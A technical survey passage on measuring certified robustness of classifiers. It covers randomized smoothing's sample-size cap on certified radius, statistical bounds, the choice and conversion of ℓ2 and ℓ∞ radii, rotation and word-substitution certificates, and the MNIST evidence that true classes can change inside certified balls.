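| σ | Cap | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
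|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The certified accuracy of the classifier with σ = 0.50 falls from 29% at a radius of 1.5 to zero at 2.0. The zero follows from the sample size alone, so it does not show that the classifier stops being robust between the two radii. The paper's summary table mistakenly attributes the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50, with a clean accuracy of 57%. A radius of 2.0 is above the cap for that noise level, and the detailed results show that the figure belongs to σ = 1.00, where clean accuracy is only 44%.

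Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, traced part of the drop to the Clopper–Pearson bound. A count can take only n + 1 values, so the bound is usually lower than α requires. When the true p_A is above α^(1/n), for instance, the bound is never too high, although it is allowed to be 0.1% of the time. He proposed drawing a random number W between 0 and 1 and using it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. For a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 samples, W = 0.5 raises the cap from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, and W = 0.1 raises it to 3.91σ.

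Voráček proved that no other valid interval is tighter. His method replaces the sudden drop with a short tail, so reported certified accuracy rises slightly near the cap and hardly changes elsewhere. The drawback is that two images with identical votes can receive different radii by chance.

### Approximate certified accuracy

Cohen and colleagues call their figure "approximate" certified accuracy. It is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label and a large enough radius, but any of these certificates may be false. If g is not both correct and robust at an image, CERTIFY still counts it with probability up to α.

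At α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images therefore yields at most 10 false certificates on average. The expected number is usually lower, because only images that do not qualify for a certificate can receive a false one. If 3,900 of the images did not qualify, the average would be at most 3.9.

Appendix D of the paper turns the approximate figure into a proper lower bound. Let a be the approximate certified accuracy on m test images, and let ρ be the acceptable probability that the final bound is wrong. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true share of images at which g is correct and robust is at least

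(1/(1 − α)) × [a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)]

The first subtraction removes the expected share of false certificates, and the other two allow for the chance that a run produces more than expected. With α and ρ set to 0.001, the ImageNet figure of 49% on 500 images has a lower bound of 48.0%. For a figure of 61% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the bound is 60.8%. Cohen and colleagues considered the difference negligible and reported the approximate figures.

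This bound limits how many certificates are false but doesn't identify which ones. For all 10,000 certificates to hold at once with 99.9% confidence, one can run CERTIFY with α = 0.0000001, which lowers the cap only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

### The ideal classifier and the program that runs

As *Position* (2025) describes, the method certifies the smoothed classifier g, so the base network may still have adversarial examples very close to a certified image. Nobody can run g, because its label depends on exact probabilities, so Cohen and colleagues label images with a second procedure, PREDICT. It draws n noisy copies of the image, compares the counts of the two most common labels, and tests whether the difference would be plausible if both labels were equally likely. If not, it returns the leading label,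 and otherwise it abstains. With n = 100, a significance level of α = 0.001 and all votes going to two classes, the winner needs at least 67 votes. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the results for different numbers of samples were:

| Samples n | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
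| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Most abstentions at n = 100 were on images that g mislabels, so abstaining reduced accuracy only slightly. A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples and 15 seconds with 10,000.

These rates are for ordinary test images, and an attacker can make abstention much more common. The theorem only guarantees that the correct class keeps more than half of the probability inside the ball, and near the edge it may have barely more than half. For example, with σ = 0.25, an image with p_A = 0.9 has a certified radius of 0.32. After a perturbation of 0.3, the probability of the correct class could be as low as 0.53. PREDICT would then abstain more than 99% of the time with 100 samples, but would nearly always return the correct label with 10,000.

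An image can therefore count towards certified accuracy at a radius where the running program would usually give no answer. The certificate rules out a confident wrong answer, apart from the small failure probabilities. A stricter condition is more informative for a system that must always answer. Cohen and colleagues note that one could certify a radius within which the top class leads by some margin. In the two-class case, the same proof guarantees the top class a probability of at least q within the radius σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Requiring q = 0.75 in the example reduces the certified radius from 0.32 to 0.15.

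### The cost of certification

CERTIFY took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using one graphics processor. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours, which helps to explain why Cohen and colleagues certified only every hundredth image.

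Measuring certified accuracy at a single radius only requires knowing whether p_A is above Φ(ε/σ), which takes far less information than CERTIFY collects. At ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, this threshold is 0.977, and 301 unanimous votes would be enough to certify that p_A is above it. But a researcher cannot simply keep sampling and stop when the result looks good, because each check adds another chance of a false certificate.

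Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often they are checked. One version updates the interval only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, and allows a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at the check after 2ᵏ samples. These probabilities add up to α. If they are used entirely for the lower bound, an image whose samples all get the same label passes the threshold of 0.977 at the check after 512 samples, instead of after 100,000. Only images close to the threshold, on either side, need many samples.

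The guarantee is as strong as before, so the reduced computation does not inflate certified accuracy. However, a run that stops once it has decided whether an input is certified at one radius does not provide the full curve of certified accuracy against radius.

### Tighter estimates from the same samples

CERTIFY abstains whenever the top class has less than half of the votes, even if every other class has far fewer. For example, if p_A = 0.45 and no other class has a probability above 0.10, CERTIFY abstains, although the formula that uses both probabilities gives a radius of 0.58σ. But that formula requires an upper bound on the probability of every other class, and the usual correction divides α by the number of classes. On ImageNet, this means a failure probability of one in a million for each class, which makes the bounds looser.

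Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce this penalty by grouping the classes. They use the initial 100 samples to find the leading classes and merge most of the others into one group. On ImageNet, they then need to divide α by only three to five. Because the merged group counts as a single rival, the method keeps the strongest rivals out of it.

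They tested the method with 10,000 samples on 500 ImageNet images. It kept most of the usual correction's advantage at large radii and most of the Clopper–Pearson method's advantage at small radii. The method needs no extra network evaluations, and its results are still probabilistic lower bounds. At large radii, they cannot be compared directly with results from 100,000 samples, because the two sample sizes cap the certifiable radius at different values.

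Delattre and colleagues also plot a second, higher curve, which assumes that the base classifier's scores change only gradually. Their formula needs a local Lipschitz constant, which they estimate with a search similar to an attack. The search can miss the steepest direction, so the estimate may be too low and the radius too large. They describe this curve as an approximation to explain the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, not a guarantee, so it does not show certified accuracy.

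The cap provides a quick check on such claims. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, reports a certified accuracy of 53.8% at every listed radius from 3.0 to 4.5, where the standard method's certified accuracy is zero. If both methods used the same votes and confidence level, the reported accuracies cannot be valid at those radii. No deterministic bound with a failure probability of α can exceed α^(1/n) after n unanimous votes, so a better estimator may slightly shift the radius at which accuracy drops to zero but cannot remove the drop.

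### Predicting the vote instead of sampling it

Two papers from 2026 replace the noisy copies with a prediction. Park and colleagues record the votes on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image, then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. On held-out images, they compare the surrogate's predicted top share with a lower bound from sampling, and use the comparison to choose a single correction to subtract from all later predictions. Certifying a new image then takes one evaluation instead of 10,000.

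Reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.26%, compared with 70.88% with sampling, and the two methods differed by at most 0.84 percentage points across four data sets. But these figures are for radius 0, where an image counts if its predicted label is correct and the lower bound on p_A is above one half. Both methods also used a failure probability of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001.

A failure probability of 0.25 also means something different for the surrogate. With sampling, each image has at most a 0.25 chance of error, and repeating the procedure gives an independent result. The surrogate's guarantee is an average over images, so the surrogate may overestimate p_A for the same images every time. The correction is chosen so that about a quarter of the calibration images still have a prediction above their sampled bound.

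The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, which is not true of images chosen by an attacker. When the certified radius is positive, then with the stated probability, the surrogate gives the original image the same label as g, and g keeps that label throughout the ball. But if an attacker submits a perturbed image, the surrogate must label that image anew, and the certificate does not guarantee that its label will match g's.

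The surrogate reduces total computation only with heavy use. On CIFAR-10, it has to be used on about 50,000 images to make up for the computation needed to train it. That is five times the size of the test set, so it would not reduce the total computation for a single benchmark run.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) treat most of the network as linear near the image, so they can approximate how noise in the pixels spreads to the scores without training a surrogate. They convert the result into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, and sample from it instead of running the network again. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

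Those higher figures mean something different from Voráček's, because their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for the certificate, but its validity depends on how well that distribution matches the network's real votes. If the distribution overstates p_A for an image, drawing more samples from it will not correct the radius.

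## How the norm and the radius are chosen

Researchers have to choose a norm and a radius before they can report certified accuracy. Most use one of a few customary settings, which makes results from different papers easier to compare. The radii below are for pixel values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet consists of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.

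| Data set | Norm | Radius | Early use | Reason given for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | certificates, 2017 | none |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | attacks, 2017 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | certificates, 2018 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | attacks, 2017 | none at first, later custom |
| Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | certificates, 2020 | custom |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | ℓ2 | 36/255 | certificates, 2018 | similar volume to the ℓ∞ ball at 2/255 |
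| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | ℓ2 | 72/255, 108/255 | later certificates | none; multiples of 36/255 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | certificates, 2019 | none |

### Where the settings come from

Raghunathan et al. and Wong and Kolter, who published the first proved error rates, both used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on MNIST. Wong and Kolter chose smaller radii for some other data sets, such as 0.05 for recordings of human movement and 0.01 for photographs of house numbers. They didn't explain these radii in their main text, but they said they used the ℓ∞ norm because images within a small ℓ∞ distance of each other can look identical.

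The radii of 0.3 and 8/255 come from adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wanted the allowed perturbations to reflect which images people see as similar, but did not derive either number from that aim.

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) reported certified results at radii of 2/255 and 8/255. They described 8/255 as typical of empirical work, and a group led by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham had already proved an error bound at 2/255.

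The radius of 1/255 first appeared in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which used it for ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, a dataset similar to Tiny ImageNet. The earliest Tiny ImageNet result that Mao and colleagues quote at this radius comes from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) justified the same radius only as "following prior works".

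The ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is the only one in the table with a calculation behind it. Wong and colleagues wanted an ℓ2 ball with roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball at 2/255. For images with d pixel values, they used the approximation

ε₂ = √(d/π) × ε∞

For MNIST, d = 784, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 becomes an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. This is about half the smallest distance between any two digits in the data set, which is reported to be at least 3.24.

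A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072 and the formula gives a radius of 62.5/255. The formula gives the customary 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels, so that value probably comes from a mistake.

The two balls would not be interchangeable even if their volumes matched. If every pixel value changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the average squared change is ε²/3, and the typical distance from the original image is √(3,072/3) × ε = 32ε. At ε = 2/255 this is 64/255, so almost the whole ℓ∞ ball lies outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255.

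Cohen and colleagues did not explain why they chose their ImageNet radii, but they illustrated the scale. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel value by the full 255 steps from darkest to brightest, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

### Visibility, custom and feasibility

Ideally, the ball would contain only changes that should not affect the label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that very small radii meet this condition. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not depend on changes below that size.

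For MNIST, researchers accepted a much larger radius of 0.25, because each pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the digits despite the visible changes. This argument has a limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a trial in which participants were poor at detecting small perturbations but much better at detecting large ones. The researchers concluded that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice.

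Visible perturbations can still be worth certifying against. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses that adversarial examples do not have to be imperceptible. But if the radius is too large, the true class can change inside the ball, as human evaluators found for some altered digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

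The settings have lasted by custom. Researchers have a strong incentive to reuse them because a result at a new radius can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues uses exactly the five ℓ∞ settings in the table, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) still reports ImageNet results at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

The radii also seem to reflect what the methods of the time could certify, though researchers rarely say so. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that gives every image the same label has a certified error of 90%. Dvijotham's group had proved a bound of 80% at a radius of 2/255. Wong and colleagues reduced this to 46.11% with a single network, but at 8/255 their best single network still had a certified error of 78.22%. At a larger radius, they would have had little improvement over the constant classifier to report.

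Researchers adopted larger radii on some datasets as methods improved. The best single network of Wong and colleagues had a certified error of 43.10% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. Gowal and colleagues reached 8.05% later that year, and 14.88% at a radius of 0.4. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* then used 0.4 as its main MNIST setting. But on the shrunken ImageNet photographs, Gowal and colleagues certified only about 6% of the images even at 1/255, while always giving the same label would have certified 0.1%.

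None of these reasons involves an estimate of what a real attacker could do. Certified accuracy at 2/255 is useful for comparing networks, but it does not imply that a radius of 2/255 is large enough for safety in any particular use.

### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

A certificate in one norm always implies a certificate in the other, usually with a much smaller radius. Let δ be a perturbation of d pixel values. If no value changes by more than ε, the sum of the squared changes is at most dε², so the ℓ2 norm is at most √d × ε. In the other direction, no single change can exceed the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation. Together,

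‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞

An ℓ2 certificate with radius r covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d, where d is the input dimension. It covers no larger ℓ∞ ball, because the corners of a larger ball would be more than ℓ2 distance r from the input. An ℓ∞ certificate with radius ε covers the ℓ2 ball of the same radius.

For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4. An ℓ2 certificate must reach 0.43 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and 1.74 to cover 8/255. The customary ℓ2 radii cover much less:

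| Data set | Pixel values | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 36/255 | 0.65/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 108/255 | 1.95/255 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 36/255 | 0.32/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.5 | 0.33/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3 | 1.97/255 |

An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255, the smallest customary ℓ2 radius, does not cover a change as small as one brightness step in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, less than a quarter of 36/255.

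A linear classifier shows how much a conversion can lose. If the margin is m at some image and the weights on the pixel values are w, the exact radii are

ℓ∞ radius = m/‖w‖₁  and  ℓ2 radius = m/‖w‖₂

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The two-pixel classifier from the first section had weights 3 and −4 and a margin of 0.35, so its exact radii are 0.05 in ℓ∞ and 0.07 in ℓ2. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √2 gives 0.0495, which is almost the exact ℓ∞ radius. Little is lost because the two weights have similar sizes.

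Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 divides it by 55.4, the square root of the 3,072 values in an image. The result is a valid lower bound, but a low one does not show that the classifier is weak in ℓ∞. If the classifier used only one of those values, for example, its exact radii in the two norms would be equal.

### Why methods do best in their own norm

Interval bounds start with a separate range for each pixel value, and together these ranges form exactly an ℓ∞ ball. To certify an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255, plain interval bounds have to enclose it in a box where every value can change by 36/255. The corners of that box are up to 55 times as far from the image as the edge of the ℓ2 ball.

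Cohen and colleagues proved that, under Gaussian smoothing, the class probabilities alone cannot certify anything outside the ℓ2 ball. The largest ℓ∞ ball that these probabilities can certify is therefore the largest one that fits inside the ℓ2 ball.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the largest possible ℓ2 radius is 0.95, so certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 must be zero. On ImageNet, even an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.04. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0.

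Certified training strengthens the effect because it adapts the network to one ball. The bound of Wong and colleagues includes the radius times a norm of a vector that acts like the weights of a linear classifier. This is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ perturbations and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 perturbations. They could therefore train for either type of perturbation by changing one term, but the resulting networks differed.

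Robustness in one norm may not carry over to another. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained for ℓ∞ perturbations, also kept good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks up to a radius of 4.5. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) tested the same defence with more kinds of attack and found it highly vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations and to changes of a few pixels. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the result from the stronger attacks supersedes the earlier one.

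Research on certificates has largely split between ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Mao and colleagues compare training methods only for ℓ∞ perturbations, while Hu and colleagues consider only ℓ2. A fair comparison between an ℓ∞ method and an ℓ2 method would have to certify both in the same norm, preferably with networks trained for that norm. The radius can also change which method does better. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues did better than Wong and colleagues at 8/255 but worse at 2/255.

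### Certifying several norms at once

A researcher can also count only the images that have a certificate in every norm of interest. The separate accuracies do not determine this joint accuracy. If 60% of the images have an ℓ∞ certificate and 50% have an ℓ2 certificate, the share with both can be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

Sometimes certificates in two norms imply a surprisingly strong one in a third. The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes, and the exact ℓ1 radius of a linear classifier is its margin divided by its largest absolute weight. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so

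ℓ2 radius ≥ √(ℓ1 radius × ℓ∞ radius)

Suppose a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images has an ℓ1 radius of 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The ℓ1 radius alone guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 4.6/255, and the ℓ∞ radius alone guarantees 2/255, but together they guarantee 22.6/255.

The same reasoning works for a ReLU network if both balls lie in a region where no ReLU switches between active and inactive, because the network is linear there. Croce and Hein used it in *Provable Robustness against All Adversarial ℓp-Perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2020). They trained networks for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness and obtained certificates for all the norms in between.

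### Pixel scale, normalization and resolution

The same ε can mean different perturbations if the pixel scales differ. Mądry and colleagues' ε of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's label for an ImageNet photograph with ε = 0.007, which was one 8-bit step on the scale their network used. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step is 0.0039. Their ε of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applied to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the range from black to white.

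Per-channel normalization can cause the same confusion. Many networks first subtract the average value of each colour channel and then divide by its standard deviation s. A change of 8/255 in the original image becomes (8/255)/s. If s = 0.25, this is 32/255.

If a researcher instead applies a radius of 8/255 to the normalized values, the certificate covers only 2/255 in the original image. The result would appear under the harder CIFAR-10 setting although it belongs under the easier one. Treating normalization as the first layer of the network avoids this mistake. For a Lipschitz certificate, that layer multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 1/s, which is 4 here. When the channels have different standard deviations, using the smallest one gives a safe value for the whole image.

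Image resolution matters mainly for ℓ2 radii. Suppose we enlarge a 56 × 56 image and its perturbation to 224 × 224 by replacing each pixel with a 4 × 4 block of copies. Both look the same as before, and the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is unchanged, but its ℓ2 norm is four times as large because there are 16 times as many squared changes to add up. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 at the lower resolution therefore corresponds to 2.0 at the higher one.

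A fixed ℓ2 radius is less demanding for larger images. The ImageNet radius of 0.5 is over three times the CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, but if the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value changes by only half as much. With the same even spread, a radius of 36/255 allows half as much change per value on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

Cohen and colleagues point out that smoothing can make up for this, because larger images remain recognisable under more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of the enlarged image divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. The network can therefore tolerate four times the noise level with the same class probabilities, which makes the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) four times as large.

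### Rotations and word substitutions

Many changes that leave the true class unchanged are large in every norm. Wong and Kolter mention rotations, shifts and specially made glasses that fooled face recognition software. Suppose one row of an image has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shifting it one pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. One value has changed by 1, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1, and a ball of that radius contains every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. A useful certificate for shifts has to cover the shifted copies of the image without covering every other image within that distance.

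For rotations, the ε-ball gives way to the set of all copies of the image rotated by up to a given angle. Certified accuracy then requires a proof that no rotation in this range changes the label. Checking every whole degree is not enough, because the label could change in between. An ℓ2 certificate can close the gaps:

1. Rotate the image by many closely spaced angles.
2. Find an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of these copies.
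3. Certify that all the copies have the same label and that each has an ℓ2 radius larger than this bound.

TSS, which Linyi Li and colleagues published in 2021, combined this idea with randomized smoothing and reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations within ±30°. Later, DeformRS certified classifiers against general deformations that move pixels, and GSmooth extended smoothing to transformations that have no simple formula, such as some kinds of blur. Certified accuracies from these methods are comparable only for the same transformation and range.

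For text, the radius can be the number of words an attacker may replace, with a list of permitted substitutes for each word. Suppose a program classifies a film review as positive by adding up a score for each word, and the total is 1.0 above the threshold. The worst substitutes for four of the review's words would lower the total by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other words have no substitutes. Any two substitutions lower the total by at most 0.9, but three can lower it by 1.2, so the certified radius is two words.

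Because a neural network does more than add up word scores, a verifier may have to consider every combination of substitutions. If 20 words have four substitutes each, a program can check all 3,121 versions of the text with at most two substitutions. With no limit on substitutions, there are about 95 trillion versions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval bounds to avoid checking each version in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so they enclosed a word and its substitutes in a box and followed the box through the network, as is done for pixel ranges.

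The list of allowed substitutes matters as much as the number of substitutions. Adding words to the list can lower but not raise certified accuracy at a given number of substitutions. If the list contains poor synonyms, the classifier may have to keep its label even when the meaning of the text has changed.

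## When the true class changes inside the ball

Certified accuracy counts any change of label inside the ε-ball as a failure. If a perturbation within the radius can turn a 3 into an 8, a good classifier should change its label, but doing so lowers its certified accuracy.

### The argument

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied altered images that people assign to a new class while the classifier keeps the old label. They call this failure excessive invariance. The argument against certified accuracy runs as follows:

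1. For some share s of the test images, the ε-ball contains an image that people assign to a different class.
2. A classifier that labels a test image correctly and has a certificate there gives the same label to every image in the ball.
3. It therefore mislabels the image whose class has changed, so the proof of robustness is also a proof of this error.
4. A classifier that agreed with people on every image could not be locally robust at any of these test images. Its certified accuracy would be at most 1 − s.
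5. A classifier with a certified accuracy c above 1 − s must make such errors near at least c + s − 1 of the test images. Each further point of certified accuracy adds a point to this minimum.

If s is 30%, for example, a perfect classifier can reach a certified accuracy of at most 70%. A classifier that reaches 90% must make errors of this kind near at least 20% of the test images.

Steps 2 to 5 follow from the definitions, so the dispute is about the size of s. It can only grow with the radius.

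### How a worse classifier can score higher

A classifier that always gives the same label scores only 10% when there are ten equally common classes, but the problem is harder to see when there are two. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes a smoothed classifier that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. Its certified accuracy at high noise was about 45%, largely from the faces that were not smiling.

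Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a useful classifier with the same weakness. It rounds every pixel of an MNIST digit to 0 or 1 before classifying it. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so a perturbation has to change them by nearly 0.5 to change their rounded values. But two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after rounding, so the classifier must give them the same label.

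The follow-up paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), contains an artificial task in which the measure ranks two classifiers in the wrong order. Each input has one feature equal to 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. A second feature is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the test data, because whoever assembled the data removed unusual cases.

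A classifier that uses only the ±0.5 feature always agrees with the true class. But an ℓ∞ perturbation slightly larger than 0.5 flips its prediction, so its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99 is zero. A classifier that uses only the ±1 feature has robust accuracy close to 100% at that radius, although an attacker can make it wrong on every input by changing the true class.

MNIST also has features of this kind. The number of bright pixels should have little bearing on whether a digit is an 8, but in this data set it predicts this fairly well, even under perturbations of 0.4.

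### Digits that people relabelled

To measure how often the class changes, the two papers used an algorithm that does not depend on any classifier. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, it searched the training digits of other classes for the closest match. It could rotate these training digits by up to 20°, shift them by up to six pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. It then changed the value of every pixel in the test digit by at most ε to bring it closer to the match.

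Another version limited the number of changed pixels instead (the ℓ0 norm). It grouped the differences into clusters and kept only those needed to form the new digit, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The altered digits often received a new label:

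| Alteration | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Few pixels, by algorithm | 55% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Some of these figures depend on how many evaluators must agree on a new label. When at least 70% had to agree, Jacobsen and colleagues counted 48% for the few-pixel version and 14% for the algorithm at 0.3. The higher figures are probably based on the most common answer.

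The researchers then measured how often several networks agreed with the new human labels on the relabelled digits alone. All the networks were 99% accurate on unaltered digits. ABS is a defence that compares an image with what a generative model of each digit can produce, and Binary ABS does the same after rounding the pixels.

| Network | Few pixels (2019) | Few pixels (2020) | ℓ∞ 0.3 (2019) | ℓ∞ 0.3 (2020) | ℓ∞ 0.4 (2020) |
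|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 2.0 | 27% | 27% | 5% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 58% | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 38% | 38% | 0% | 19% | 27% |

In the 2020 figures, every defended network agrees with people less often than the undefended one. The 2019 figures don't show this at a radius of 0.3, where the undefended network was also wrong every time. The samples are also small, since 33% of the relabelled digits at 0.3 is about seven images. The evidence that defended networks keep the old label is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do worse than an undefended network.

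### A provably robust network

Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network from Huan Zhang's group that had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 digits that an algorithm had altered within this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about what guessing would achieve. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed the original label for images that now showed a different digit.

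People relabelled 88% of the hand-altered digits at a radius of 0.4, so a classifier that always agreed with them could have a certified accuracy of at most about 12% at that radius. A classifier with 87% certified accuracy therefore makes errors within that radius of at least about 75% of the test images.

At a radius of 0.3, the ceiling is about 74%. Wong and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 57% at this radius, which is below the ceiling, but Gowal and colleagues reached 92%, which is 18 points above it. Part of the improvement must therefore come from images whose class can change inside the ball. The ceiling is estimated from only 50 hand-altered digits, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 60% to 85%, but even 85% is below 92%. A more thorough search for class changes could only lower the ceiling.

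Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks adversarially at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even training at radii below 0.1 lowered agreement somewhat. But those digits were at least 0.3 away from the originals, so these errors were a side effect of the training and not a requirement of robustness at 0.1. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

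### Did the altered digits have the right labels?

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found that the algorithm did not label its own images correctly. They asked ten people to relabel 500 of the images and trained networks with each set of labels. Retraining an ordinary network with the algorithm's labels reduced its clean accuracy from 99.9% to 7.9%, while using the human labels reduced it only to 95.0%.

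This is a good reason to distrust any count based on the algorithm's labels. It does not affect the figures above, which use human labels. The low success rates already showed that the algorithm often fails to produce a new digit.

Rauter and colleagues confirmed the main finding. Their ordinary network agreed with people on 80.0% of the hand-altered digits. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.3 lowered agreement to 57.9% and raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 0% to 88.9%. Training on both kinds of altered image at once gave 71.0% agreement and 79.0% accuracy under the attack.

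### The distance between classes

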